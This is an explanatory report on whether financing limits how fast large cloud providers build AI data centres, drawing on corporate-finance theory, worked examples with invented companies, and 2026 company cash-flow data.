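# Whether Financing Limits the Pace of AI Data-Centre Construction by Large Cloud Providers

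## What it means for money to limit AI construction

Hyperscalers are companies that run cloud data centres at the largest scale. They fill very large buildings with computers, which they rent to other businesses or use to run their own products. The name usually covers five American companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Oracle. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet all have big rental businesses. Microsoft told investors that its rental business, Azure, took in more than $100 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising and builds largely for its own use. Oracle, which has long sold database software, is the smallest of the five and is building much of its new capacity for a single customer, OpenAI.

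For most of their history these companies paid for data centres out of the cash their businesses earned. To build for AI, most of the five now also raise money from bondholders, new shareholders, landlords and private lenders. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four larger companies' expected spending in 2026 at a combined $720 billion to $740 billion. Money may therefore now limit how fast new compute (capacity for training and running AI models) comes into service. It is also possible that power, chips, memory and building work still set the pace, and that the outside money only pays for what they allow.

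### What a gigawatt costs

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), and the equipment that powers and cools them. A standard Nvidia rack, or cabinet, is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry through satellite pictures and permits. Air cannot cool a rack this dense, so liquid runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to water, which chillers or cooling towers outside then cool. A substation connects the site to the grid, some sites also burn gas in their own turbines, and diesel generators provide backup power. A single GPU costs between $25,000 and $40,000, according to Fortune (2026).

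Builders measure AI data centres by electrical power. One gigawatt would serve around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). At the time, Epoch AI estimated the capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Its *Methodology* now uses $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. The cost per gigawatt drawn by the whole site is lower, typically $30 billion, because the site's power also runs cooling and lighting.

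*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports a more detailed breakdown from the broker Bernstein, which puts the total at $35 billion per gigawatt. GPUs account for 39% of that (about $14 billion) and networking for 13%. Mechanical and electrical systems account for close to a third, including about 6% for generators and turbines, 5% for transformers and 4% for backup batteries. Together with Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion for everything except computing equipment, these shares suggest that concrete, steel and land are a small part of the cost. Nvidia has given a higher total of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, and Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports the manufacturer Foxconn's figure of $47 billion for sites with Nvidia's newer chips.

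An item's share of the cost is a poor predictor of how much it can delay a project. Transformers account for a twentieth of Bernstein's total, but a data centre can't run without them. A company can have $33 billion of a $35 billion project ready to spend and still wait a year for the rest of the equipment.

### Profit and cash in an invented company

Company accounts report profit and cash separately, and a data-centre boom makes the two diverge. An invented cloud company, Quarry, starts the year with $20 billion in the bank and no debt. Over the year, its customers pay it $100 billion, and it spends $45 billion on wages, electricity, taxes and other running costs. The remaining $55 billion is its operating cash flow, the cash a business generates from its operations before any investment spending.

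In January Quarry also spends $65 billion on data centres, of which $45 billion goes on servers and $20 billion on buildings. This spending on long-lived assets is its capital expenditure, or capex. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus cash capex, and Quarry's is negative $10 billion.

Profit is quite different, because accountants spread the $65 billion over the years they expect the assets to last. The yearly charge is called depreciation. If the servers last five years and the buildings twenty, the new servers add $9 billion to this year's costs and the new buildings add $1 billion. Equipment from earlier years adds another $12 billion.

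| Quarry's year, $ billion | Cash | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Received from customers | 100 | 100 |
| Running costs | −45 | −45 |
| New servers and buildings | −65 | |
| Depreciation | | −22 |
| Result | −10 (free cash flow) | 33 |

Most companies' cash-flow statements work in the other direction. *Anatomy of a statement of cash flows*, a guide by staff at the SEC, the American securities regulator, explains that these statements start from profit and add back depreciation because it involves no cash payment. For Quarry, that is 33 plus 22, or 55 again.

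A company can thus be very profitable and short of cash at the same time. Amazon (2026) reported its highest operating margin ever in the same quarter that its free cash flow over twelve months reached minus $42.4 billion. If Quarry built nothing the next year and its business stayed the same, its free cash flow would rise to $55 billion while its profit barely changed. Negative free cash flow in a year of heavy building is therefore weak evidence of trouble, but it does mean the company must draw on savings, lenders or shareholders. Quarry's $10 billion shortfall and the $5 billion dividend it pays shareholders would together cut its bank balance to $5 billion. Its managers prefer to keep $20 billion, so they sell $15 billion of bonds.

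The profit column also depends on an estimate of how long chips last. Hyperscalers assume five or six years, but some investors, including Michael Burry, think three or four is more realistic, according to the financial data company FactSet (2026). If Quarry depreciated its servers over three years, the expense would be $15 billion a year and its profit would drop to $27 billion, but its free cash flow would not change.

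Leases complicate both columns. Suppose that on 31 December Quarry moves into a data centre that a landlord has built for it at a cost of $10 billion, on a lease that covers most of the building's life. Accountants treat such a contract as a finance lease, much like a purchase on credit. Quarry records an asset and a debt-like liability of about $10 billion each, but has not yet paid any cash. Its cash capex for the year is still $65 billion, but a company that counts new finance leases as capex would report $75 billion. For this reason, Epoch AI leaves out new finance leases when it compares the five companies' cash with their spending. The usual definition of free cash flow also leaves out later repayments of the lease's principal. For the year to September 2024, Amazon reported free cash flow of $47.7 billion before those repayments and $44.9 billion after them.

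A lease that is short relative to the building's life usually counts as an operating lease. It also goes on the balance sheet, but the rent is a running cost and never appears as capex. Under American rules, a company classifies and measures a lease only on the day it commences, according to Deloitte's *Differences Between ASC 842 and Previous Guidance Under ASC 840*, so a signed contract for a building still under construction is an off-balance-sheet commitment. In July 2026 Microsoft raised the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that more of its future leases would become operating leases as a result, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. A 15-year lease, for example, covers the whole of the old assumed life but only three-fifths of the new one. Reported capex can therefore fall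 even if the company installs just as many racks.

### Refusal, price and restraint

Money can slow construction in three ways, each of which leaves different evidence. The simplest is refusal, where a company has a site, a customer and a place in the queue for chips, but nobody will lend to it at any interest rate. Something close to this happens in parts of the market. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, note that unfinished construction, uncertain power and dependence on a few tenants can put a project outside what banks and bond buyers normally finance. Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers, has financed some of these projects. The funds they studied charged AI-related borrowers 6.2 percentage points above a reference rate, against 6.1 for everyone else, so these lenders do not appear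 to be turning AI borrowers away. But the sample includes software and data firms as well as data-centre builders, and it covers only loans that were made, so it leaves out projects that every lender refused.

The price of financing limits construction more gradually. Lenders are willing, but the project is no longer profitable at the rate they charge. Epoch AI puts the cost of a gigawatt at $26 billion for computing equipment and $12 billion for the site. Suppose the equipment cost is spread over five years and the site cost over fifteen, in equal yearly payments that include a return on the money tied up. The payments total about $7.7 billion a year at a 7% return and $8.4 billion, a tenth more, at 10%. The lifetime of the chips matters far more. In Epoch AI's own model of a one-gigawatt site, which includes electricity and other running costs, the yearly total is about $13 billion if the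 equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

Borrowing costs for the strongest borrowers would therefore have to rise a long way before they stopped a project with paying customers. Meta sold 30-year bonds in October 2025 at 0.98 percentage points above US government bonds, according to IESE Insight, a business school's publication. If that credit spread doubled and applied to the whole project, the yearly cost would rise by about 3%. A company that borrows at five percentage points more than Meta faces a yearly cost about a sixth higher for the same building and chips, and some of its projects may well become unprofitable.

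Restraint is the hardest of the three to observe. Managers could raise money at a tolerable price but choose not to, because they want to protect a credit rating, a dividend or the share price. The wish to protect a rating sets a soft limit on borrowing. FactSet puts the usual threshold for a downgrade of the four larger companies at net debt of 1.0 to 1.5 times EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), and finds all four well below it. Quarry ends its year with $15 billion of bonds, a $10 billion lease and $20 billion of cash, so its net debt is $5 billion against EBITDA of more than $55 billion. It could run the same cash deficit for about three more years before reaching the lower end of that range, or a $50 billion deficit for one year.

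Shareholders can also put pressure on managers to limit spending. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta's shares fell 7% the day after the company announced negative free cash flow for the third quarter of 2026, though it held more than $82 billion in cash and securities. Issuing new shares would dilute existing owners, and issuing bonds would add expense and risk. But a falling share price does not by itself show that managers are holding back, and in the same results Meta raised the lower end of its spending plan for the year. Financing restrains managers when they plan to spend less than they otherwise would have, which is hard to observe because companies seldom publish the plans they dropped.

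### A test for the binding constraint

A binding constraint is the input that would speed up construction if it were easier to get and the other inputs stayed the same. Money is the binding constraint if more financing from investors on present terms would bring more compute into service within one or two years.

Financing fairly clearly did not limit Microsoft's AI construction in the autumn of 2025. CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* reported that Amy Hood, the company's chief financial officer, told analysts that for some years Microsoft had not really been short of processors but of "the space or the power" to put them in. If it had issued more bonds to buy chips, it would have had nowhere to install them.

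Taken literally, the test detects when companies are refused money but misses many of the other ways financing can limit construction. A company that finds today's interest rate too high will not take more money at that rate, and neither will one whose managers are protecting its credit rating. If a company declines, the next question is whether cheaper money, or money that did not count against its rating, would have led it to build more. If not, something other than financing is limiting construction.

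Money can limit construction at one company but not at another in the same month. Oracle's S&P credit rating is one notch above the speculative grades, so it could lose access to the largest bond market if it borrows more, while Microsoft has room to borrow for years. The neoclouds, younger and smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips, depend on borrowed money from the start. More money can also speed up one company without speeding up the industry. A single builder with new funding can outbid a rival for transformers or memory and finish sooner. But if every builder gets the same funding and factories cannot produce more, prices rise and total construction hardly changes. Some of this has already happened. FactSet attributes part of the growth in 2026 capex plans to more expensive components, especially memory.

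Whether money limits construction also depends on the period considered. Among the sites in Epoch AI's database in late 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. For its timelines, Epoch AI assumes about 150 days between a finished roof and first operation. New funding can fill a finished hall with chips within months if chips are available, but it will rarely turn an empty site into a working gigawatt within a year. Over several years it can do more, because suppliers have time to build turbine and chip factories. A company that money does not limit now can also become limited later, because savings and unused borrowing capacity can cover a deficit for a year or two, but a deficit that keeps growing uses them up.

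### From cash to borrowing

Up to 2024 the five companies paid for nearly all their building from operating cash flow. In fiscal 2024, according to FactSet, new debt equalled only 9% of capex. Amazon still had free cash flow of $38.2 billion that year, and $11.2 billion in 2025. Large-scale borrowing began in the autumn of 2025. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September and Meta $30 billion at the end of October, and Alphabet raised $25 billion in November. Meta also set up a $27 billion joint venture with the private-credit firm Blue Owl to pay for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana off its balance sheet. In February 2026, according to IESE Insight, Oracle raised another $30 billion and Alphabet sold a 100-year bond. By the middle of 2026 new debt had reached 32% of capex over the previous twelve months. In June Alphabet raised $84.75 billion by selling shares, the largest such sale by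 any listed company, and on July 9 S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. By the end of October Meta, too, had spent more in a quarter than its business brought in.

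## Economic theory of financing and investment races

Most of the five hyperscalers went from spending their own cash to raising outside money within about a year. In the simplest theory of corporate finance, that switch doesn't affect what a company should build. *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment* (Modigliani and Miller, 1958) sets out the conditions under which this is true. Later economists dropped those conditions one at a time to show how financing can limit investment.

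### When the source of money makes no difference

Modigliani and Miller assume that shares and bonds trade in perfect markets, that investors agree about what each company will earn on average, and that managers act for the shareholders. Taxes and the costs of bankruptcy play no part at first. A company's total value then depends only on what its assets earn, however it divides the earnings between lenders and shareholders. Miller later compared the company to a pizza, which feeds nobody better for having eight slices instead of four, as Gifford (1998) recalls in *How does M&M hold up today?*

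It follows that a project is worth building only if it earns at least the return investors require on assets of that risk, whether the money comes from savings, bonds or new shares. In one of their examples, investors require a 10% return on a company's business, and the company can borrow at 4%. It has no debt and earns 1,000 a year, so it is worth 10,000. Its managers then borrow 100 to pay for a project that earns 8%. Shareholders lose 20, even though the project earns twice the interest rate. The company now earns 1,008 and is worth 10,080, but 100 of that belongs to the lenders, which leaves shareholders with 9,980. The low interest rate does not help shareholders because lenders have first claim on the income, which leaves shareholders with more of the risk.

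A hyperscaler's bond yield is therefore a poor guide to the return its data centres have to earn. Meta could borrow for 30 years at about one percentage point above the US government, but an investor who owned only a building full of ageing chips would want a considerably higher return. The theory also implies that a company that runs out of its own cash has no reason to drop a good project unless the required return rises.

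Modigliani and Miller allowed for exceptions. Interest is tax-deductible, which makes debt slightly cheaper than shares. They also conceded in a footnote that owners might pass up a profitable venture rather than give outsiders too large a stake in it, but they expected this to matter only for small or new firms.

### Cash first, then bonds, then shares

*Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have* (Myers and Majluf, 1984) gives a reason why financing could matter for large firms too. In its main example, a company has no cash and needs 100 for a project. Its managers know whether the existing business is worth 150 or 50, while investors think the two equally likely. The project would add 20 to the company's value if the existing business is worth 150, and 10 if it is worth 50.

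Suppose the company sold shares in both cases. Investors would value the old shares at 115, the average of 170 and 60, and the new shares would make up 100 of a total of 215. In the good case the company would be worth 270, and the old shareholders' part would be about 144, less than the 150 they would have had if the company had done nothing. Managers who act for them therefore refuse to sell shares, and a project worth 20 goes unbuilt. Investors can follow this reasoning, so they take any share sale as a sign of the bad case and pay only what the shares are worth in that case.

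If the same company had 100 in cash, it would build in both cases. Safe debt works almost as well as cash, because its value hardly depends on what the managers know. Companies should therefore spend their own cash first, then issue low-risk debt, and sell shares last. Myers and Majluf conclude that a company may pass up good investments once its opportunities exceed its operating cash flow and it has used up its capacity for low-risk debt. A hyperscaler with the lowest investment-grade rating is close to using up that capacity.

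The size of the opportunity also matters. If the project adds 100 in the good case instead of 20, the company sells underpriced shares and builds anyway, because existing shareholders gain more from the project than they lose from the underpricing. Managers who believe their public claims about AI's value should therefore accept substantial underpricing.

Alphabet departed from the predicted order with its record share sale in June 2026, when its debt was still well below the level that would threaten its rating. In Myers and Majluf's model, however, a company can sensibly sell shares early, when its managers have little information that investors lack, and save its borrowing capacity for later.

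### Refused loans and old debts

Lenders also know less than borrowers about how risky a loan is. Ordinarily, if borrowers want more money than lenders can supply, interest rates rise until enough borrowers drop out. *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1981) explains why lenders may turn some borrowers away instead. A higher rate drives off the cautious borrowers first and encourages the rest to take bigger risks, so above a certain rate, charging more lowers the lender's expected return.

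Suppose a developer borrows $100 million for a year to equip a data hall and has no other assets the lender could claim. It can rent the hall to an established tenant and receive $130 million for certain, or to a start-up that will pay $140 million with a probability of 60% and otherwise nothing. At 10% interest, the developer keeps $20 million with the established tenant and an average of $18 million with the start-up, so it chooses the established tenant. At 20%, it keeps $10 million with the established tenant and an average of $12 million with the start-up, so it chooses the start-up, and the lender collects an average of only $72 million. Because the developer prefers the start-up at any rate above 15%, that is the highest rate worth charging, and the lender refuses a developer that offers 20%.

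In Stiglitz and Weiss's model, extra funds increase lending without changing the interest rate as long as some borrowers are still waiting for loans. The ordinary rates that private-credit funds charge AI borrowers therefore don't rule out that lenders are refusing some projects. *Firm Heterogeneity, Internal Finance, and 'Credit Rationing'* argues more generally that when lenders know little about borrowers, the interest rate need not reflect how scarce credit is.

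Lenders can reduce the problem by requiring a signed lease with a strong tenant, in which case the developers they turn away should mostly be those without one. Selling shares is another solution. According to Stiglitz (1995), in *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing in Markets with Adverse Selection*, later work found that rationing disappears from the 1981 model if entrepreneurs can raise equity. However, they then face the problem that Myers and Majluf described.

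Existing debt can also block a new project, a problem economists call debt overhang. In *Determinants of corporate borrowing* (1977), Stewart Myers treated a company's growth opportunities as options, which are worth something only if the company later chooses to invest. Shareholders may decline to invest if the benefit would go to lenders.

Suppose a neocloud owes $10 billion next year, when its assets will be worth either $12 billion or $6 billion, with equal odds. Its shareholders could put $1 billion into a project that will certainly return $1.5 billion. In the good case they collect the whole $1.5 billion. In the bad case the company still can't repay its debt in full, so the lenders take everything. The shareholders would get back only $0.75 billion on average for the $1 billion they put in, so they refuse to fund the project even though it is profitable.

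Myers's argument concerns only debt with a real chance of default, so it applies to neoclouds, perhaps to Oracle, and hardly at all to Microsoft. Hackbarth and Mauer (2009) show that the order in which a company repays its lenders can also ease the problem. In the example, a new lender with first claim on the project would supply the $1 billion. A special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that holds a single project and its debt, gives lenders such a claim. Modigliani and Miller had already suggested a separate subsidiary for owners who feared that borrowing now would prevent borrowing later.

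### Managers with too much cash

These theories explain why a company might build too little, but *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) gives a reason it might build too much. Jensen argued that managers like to run large companies, so they tend to spend free cash flow on poor projects instead of returning it to shareholders. By free cash flow he meant the cash left after a company has funded every worthwhile project, which is narrower than the accounting figure of the same name. Oil companies were one of his main examples, because they kept exploring when the money would have earned more elsewhere. Debt is a remedy because missing an interest payment can lead to bankruptcy, a much more serious consequence than shareholders' disappointment at a dividend cut.

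If Jensen's account fits the hyperscalers, their spending was least disciplined when they paid for everything themselves, and the need to persuade bond buyers may now slow construction by stopping some projects that were not worth funding. Outside discipline is probably weakest at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and other shareholders cannot remove him.

### The dispute over cash-flow sensitivity

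Economists have tried to detect financing limits from company accounts, and their results are a reason for caution in interpreting the hyperscalers' figures. In 1988 Steven Fazzari, Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Petersen studied 422 American manufacturers from 1970 to 1984. They suspected that companies paying small dividends needed their cash for investment and could not replace it cheaply. To account for differences in investment opportunities, they controlled for each company's market value relative to the replacement cost of its assets. For each extra dollar of cash flow, the companies with the smallest dividends invested about 46 cents more, and those with the largest invested about 23 cents more. They interpreted the larger response as a sign of financing constraints.

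In 1997, Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales re-examined the 49 companies in the low-dividend group by reading their annual reports. In about 85% of the company-years, they found no sign that the company lacked the money to invest more. Investment was most sensitive to cash flow at the companies that never seemed short of money.

Their explanation needs a little algebra. A company has cash W, invests I and raises the difference, I − W, from outsiders at an extra cost C. Investment yields F(I), with diminishing returns. The company stops where one more dollar of investment returns just what it costs:

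F′(I) = 1 + C′(I − W)

The effect of an extra dollar of cash on investment is then

dI/dW = C″ / (C″ − F″)

How badly the company is constrained depends on C′, the premium it pays on its last dollar of outside money. The sensitivity of its investment to cash flow depends on C″, the rate at which that premium rises as it raises more, and on how fast returns on investment diminish. A company that pays a flat five percentage points extra, however much it borrows, invests far less than it otherwise would, yet its sensitivity is zero. If the premium instead starts near zero and rises slowly, the sensitivity is positive but the company loses little investment.

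Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen replied in 2000 that some of the companies Kaplan and Zingales called constrained were in financial distress and used extra cash to repay creditors. They added that a company may hold a lot of cash because it fears it won't be able to borrow. Both objections have some merit, but they don't make the sensitivity of investment to cash flow a reliable measure of financing constraints.

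For the hyperscalers, a year in which capex and operating cash flow rise together is therefore weak evidence of a constraint, because strong demand for AI services would raise both even at a company with unlimited credit. The dividend rule of 1988 would also have classed Amazon, which paid no dividend in its first 25 years on the stock market, as likely to be constrained. When capex exceeds operating cash flow, as it did in 2026, outside money was clearly available, though the company may have paid more for it than for its own. Kaplan and Zingales's method is slower but more informative. It involves finding a particular investment that the managers wanted and checking whether they could have paid for it.

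### Waiting and moving first

All of these theories treat a company as if it had no rivals. Such a company often does better to delay even a profitable project. Suppose it can build a data centre today for $10 billion, and in a year it will learn whether demand is strong or weak, which are equally likely. The centre will be worth $16 billion if demand is strong and $6 billion if it is weak. Building today gains the company $1 billion on average. If it waits, it can skip building if demand is weak, which raises the average gain to $3 billion, or about $2.7 billion after a year's discount at 10%.

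A rival can make waiting less valuable. If it signs the best customers first, a late centre is worth only $12 billion even when demand is strong. Waiting then yields about $0.9 billion, so the company builds at once. In 1985 Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed that the fear of coming second can push companies to invest so early that the leader ends up no better off than the follower. But Helen Weeds found in 2002 that two companies may both hold back longer than a single one would, because each knows that its first move would start the race.

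### A race between two companies

Suppose Quarry, the invented cloud company, has a rival of the same size called Slate, and each can spend $40 billion on extra data centres that last five years. According to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), spending on AI capacity pays only if yearly revenue covers running costs, a year's share of the original outlay, and the cost of capital on the money invested. Here the year's share is $8 billion and a 10% cost of capital adds $4 billion, so each expansion must bring in $12 billion a year after running costs.

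If neither company expands, each earns $30 billion a year. If only one does, it takes customers from the other and earns $48 billion, while the other drops to $20 billion. If both do, they share a slightly larger market and earn $34 billion each. These figures are before subtracting the cost of the expansion.

| Left for Quarry and Slate, $ billion a year | Cost of capital 10% | Cost of capital 16% |
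|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 |
| Only Quarry builds | 36 and 20 | 33.6 and 20 |
| Only Slate builds | 20 and 36 | 20 and 33.6 |
| Both build | 22 and 22 | 19.6 and 19.6 |

At 10%, Quarry does better by building, whether or not Slate builds. It gets 36 instead of 30 if Slate holds back, and 22 instead of 20 if Slate builds. Slate is in the same position, so the two face a prisoner's dilemma in which both build and get 22, although each would get 30 if neither built.

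If a company's rival also builds, building brings in an extra $14 billion, which equals the cost of the expansion when the cost of capital is 15%. At 16%, building is worthwhile only for a company that expects its rival to stay out, so one of the two stops. Above 25%, neither builds, and each company's profit returns to $30 billion. Both sets of shareholders would therefore be better off with very expensive capital than with cheap capital.

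Below 15%, the cost of capital has no effect on how much the two companies build. Real companies can cancel one site out of ten, so they would respond more gradually, but rivalry still makes them willing to pay more for capital than the projects are worth to the industry as a whole. The weaker borrower stops building first. If Slate pays 16% while Quarry still pays 10%, Slate holds back, Quarry's result rises from 22 to 36, and the industry adds half as much capacity. A hyperscaler with a strong credit rating could therefore gain from a credit squeeze that stops Oracle or a neocloud from building.

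Recent formal models of AI competition have a similar structure, although most concern AI systems rather than data centres. In *Power Couple?* (2026), two developers first choose how capable to make their systems and then set prices, and only one remains if the market is too small to support both. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models the release of new AI systems as a game in which each developer decides every month whether to pay for a new version or let the old one age. A developer whose rivals keep pace prefers to jump ahead or fall back. Competition leads to more investment than a cartel would choose, because part of each developer's gain is business taken from the others. A planner who also counted the benefits to users would want a different outcome again, and that gap is larger than the one between competition and the cartel. Restraint that suited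 Quarry's and Slate's shareholders could similarly leave their customers worse off.

Rivals who meet repeatedly might still hold back, each for as long as the other does, but each would need to notice quickly when the other stopped. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how the speed of such monitoring affects a research race between two companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* itself assumes that rivals see each other's internal progress only after a lag. Data centres are easier to watch than unreleased AI systems, since satellites can photograph them long before they open. However, American competition law forbids companies to agree to limit their output, so they would have to hold back without an agreement.

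### Executives on the risk of building too little

In July 2024, an analyst on Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024) asked whether the industry might have overbuilt by the following year. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He saw much larger downsides in not being at the front, and he argued that the equipment lasts a long time and that Alphabet could use any surplus in its other businesses. In an investment race, a builder with other uses for its servers loses less when demand disappoints. Alphabet also had plenty of money at the time, with $101 billion in cash and securities.

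In a September 2025 podcast interview, Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that the risk was "higher on the other side" (Smith 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*). He argued that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) were possible in three years and Meta had built for five, it would be out of position for the most important technology in history. This describes a project that loses most of its value if the company waits. Zuckerberg also thought it "quite possible" that AI was a bubble, according to Molla in *Zuckerberg*, so his argument does not depend on confidence that the spending will pay off.

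Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, made a similar case in October 2026, when the company was no longer covering its capex from its own cash. She said of capacity, "By the time you need it, it's too late," and confirmed that capex would rise significantly in 2027 (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, reasoned differently in February 2026. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* reports him as saying that if he bought enough computing capacity for $1 trillion of revenue and only $800 billion arrived, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Anthropic competes in the same race, but it has no advertising or retail business to absorb the losses from overbuilding. Companies that can survive such losses can worry mainly about building too late.

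Executives have an interest in making their spending sound necessary, because that makes it easier to defend to shareholders. Still, Pichai, Zuckerberg and Porat all weigh the cost of surplus capacity against the cost of arriving late, and an extra percentage point of interest is small compared with either.

### Demand as the simpler explanation

The companies may also be building because customers want more capacity than the companies have. *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning* (Shontell, 2026) reports that Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, predicted in October 2026 that cheap Chinese AI models would undercut American ones and that the boom would end in massive capital destruction. Porat, Alphabet's chief investment officer, answered that it was illogical to say both that strong demand had left Alphabet short of capacity and that Alphabet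 could not earn a return. Google Cloud's results for the second quarter of 2026 partly support her. Lake reports that revenue rose 82% to $24.8 billion and operating profit more than tripled to $8.8 billion.

Quarry and Slate would also both build if demand were the motive. Suppose neither takes customers from the other, and each earns $44 billion if it expands and $30 billion if it doesn't. At a cost of capital of 10%, both still build, but each now ends up with $32 billion, so neither would prefer that both hold back. Above 15%, both companies stop if demand is the motive, whereas under rivalry one of them keeps building until the cost of capital reaches 25%. At today's borrowing costs, the current building by all the companies is consistent with either explanation.

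A shortage of capacity is weaker evidence than Porat suggests. Customers queue when the price is low, and a company competing for market share may keep the price too low to cover its cost of capital. Google Cloud's operating profit excludes that cost and does not yet include depreciation on data centres still under construction.

The builders also fund some of the demand themselves. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how a hyperscaler buys shares in an AI developer and then gets part of the money back when the developer rents computers from it. This revenue can continue only while someone keeps funding the developers, so a financing squeeze would reduce the demand for data centres as well as the money to build them. Meta has no comparable queue of cloud customers, so it has to earn a return on its extra capacity through better advertising and products that mostly do not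 exist yet.

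## Company spending compared with cash earned

Company accounts show that the cost of building data centres is growing faster than the cash available to pay for it. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared cash capex with operating cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. It took both figures from the companies' SEC filings, totalled each across the five companies for every quarter, and extended the trends to estimate when capex would overtake operating cash flow.

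### Epoch AI's trend lines

Epoch AI assumed that each total grows by a constant percentage each year. It estimated the growth rates by ordinary least squares on the logarithms of the quarterly figures from the second quarter of 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow grew by about 23% a year and capex by about 70%. On these trends, capex overtakes operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

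With t as the number of years since the crossing (negative before it), these rates imply that

capex / operating cash flow = (1.70 / 1.23)^t

so the ratio rises by about 38% a year. On the trend lines, the five companies spent about 35% of their operating cash flow on capex in the spring of 2023 and about 85% in early 2026.

Small errors can move the crossing date by months. Under the formula, if operating cash flow were 10% higher than the trend line throughout, the crossing would come three and a half months later. When Epoch AI varied the start of its fit for operating cash flow between early 2022 and mid-2023, the crossing moved between the second and fourth quarters of 2026. Adjusting for the seasons delays the crossing by about a quarter, because Amazon collects much of its cash around Christmas.

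A more serious limitation is that Epoch AI simply extrapolated the trends and did not model how the new data centres would affect later operating cash flow. If the data centres earn good returns, operating cash flow should start growing faster a year or two after capex does, and could exceed capex again. If the returns are poor, the gap will widen faster than the trends imply.

### The third quarter of 2026

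*五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese comparison of the autumn results, gives third-quarter free cash flow for the four larger companies. The table lists these figures beside Epoch AI's date for each company.

| Company | Crossing on Epoch AI's trend | Free cash flow, Q3 2026, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already crossed | Negative in the year to May 2026 |
| Amazon | Around Q2 2026 | −33.5 |
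| Alphabet | Q1 2027 | −9.1 |
| Meta | Q3 2027 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | Q3 2028 | +18.6 |

The four figures add up to −$26.1 billion. Oracle's closest fiscal quarter runs from June to August. In its fiscal year to May 2026, Oracle's capex was 174% of its operating cash flow, up from 47% four years earlier, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026), which draws on Reuters figures. Oracle would have needed $26 billion of free cash flow in three months to bring the total for all five companies back to zero, so their combined capex had almost certainly overtaken their operating cash flow by the third quarter, as the trend implied.

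The change looks somewhat smaller over a full year than in a single quarter. In the twelve months to September, the four larger companies still had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion, according to Fitzgerald, down from $151 billion in the twelve months to June and $209 billion a year before.

Press accounts of Amazon's free cash flow differ because some give the quarterly figure and others the twelve-month figure. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports the twelve-month figure of −$42.4 billion, which Amazon also puts at the top of its own results. Amazon (2026) reported in the spring that the twelve-month figure was still slightly positive in March, at $1.2 billion, so most of the decline took place within six months.

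Amazon's operating cash flow rose 29% over that year to $168.3 billion, faster than Epoch AI's trend for the group. But its purchases of property and equipment, net of proceeds from asset sales and incentives, rose by $94.8 billion, or about $2.50 for each extra dollar of operating cash flow.

### Why Alphabet and Meta crossed early

Alphabet's capital expenditure overtook its operating cash flow in the second quarter of 2026, three quarters earlier than expected from its trend. It spent $44.9 billion that quarter and had operating cash flow of $39.1 billion, according to OpenCapital's *Alphabet Inc. GOOG Cash Flow Statement*. The gap widened to $9.1 billion in the third quarter.

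Higher capex and lower operating cash flow both contributed to Alphabet's negative free cash flow. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the company's third-quarter capex was 114% higher than a year earlier, while its operating cash flow fell 13%. If operating cash flow had instead grown by 23%, like the group's, Alphabet would have had about $8 billion of free cash flow with the same capex. If capex had grown by 70% and operating cash flow had still fallen 13%, it would have had a little under $2 billion.

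Most of the weakness in Alphabet's operating cash flow came from working capital, the cash tied up in items such as unpaid customer bills and stock in warehouses. Changes in working capital absorbed $17.4 billion in the quarter, after contributing $3.8 billion a year earlier. Excluding those changes, operating cash flow grew by about a third.

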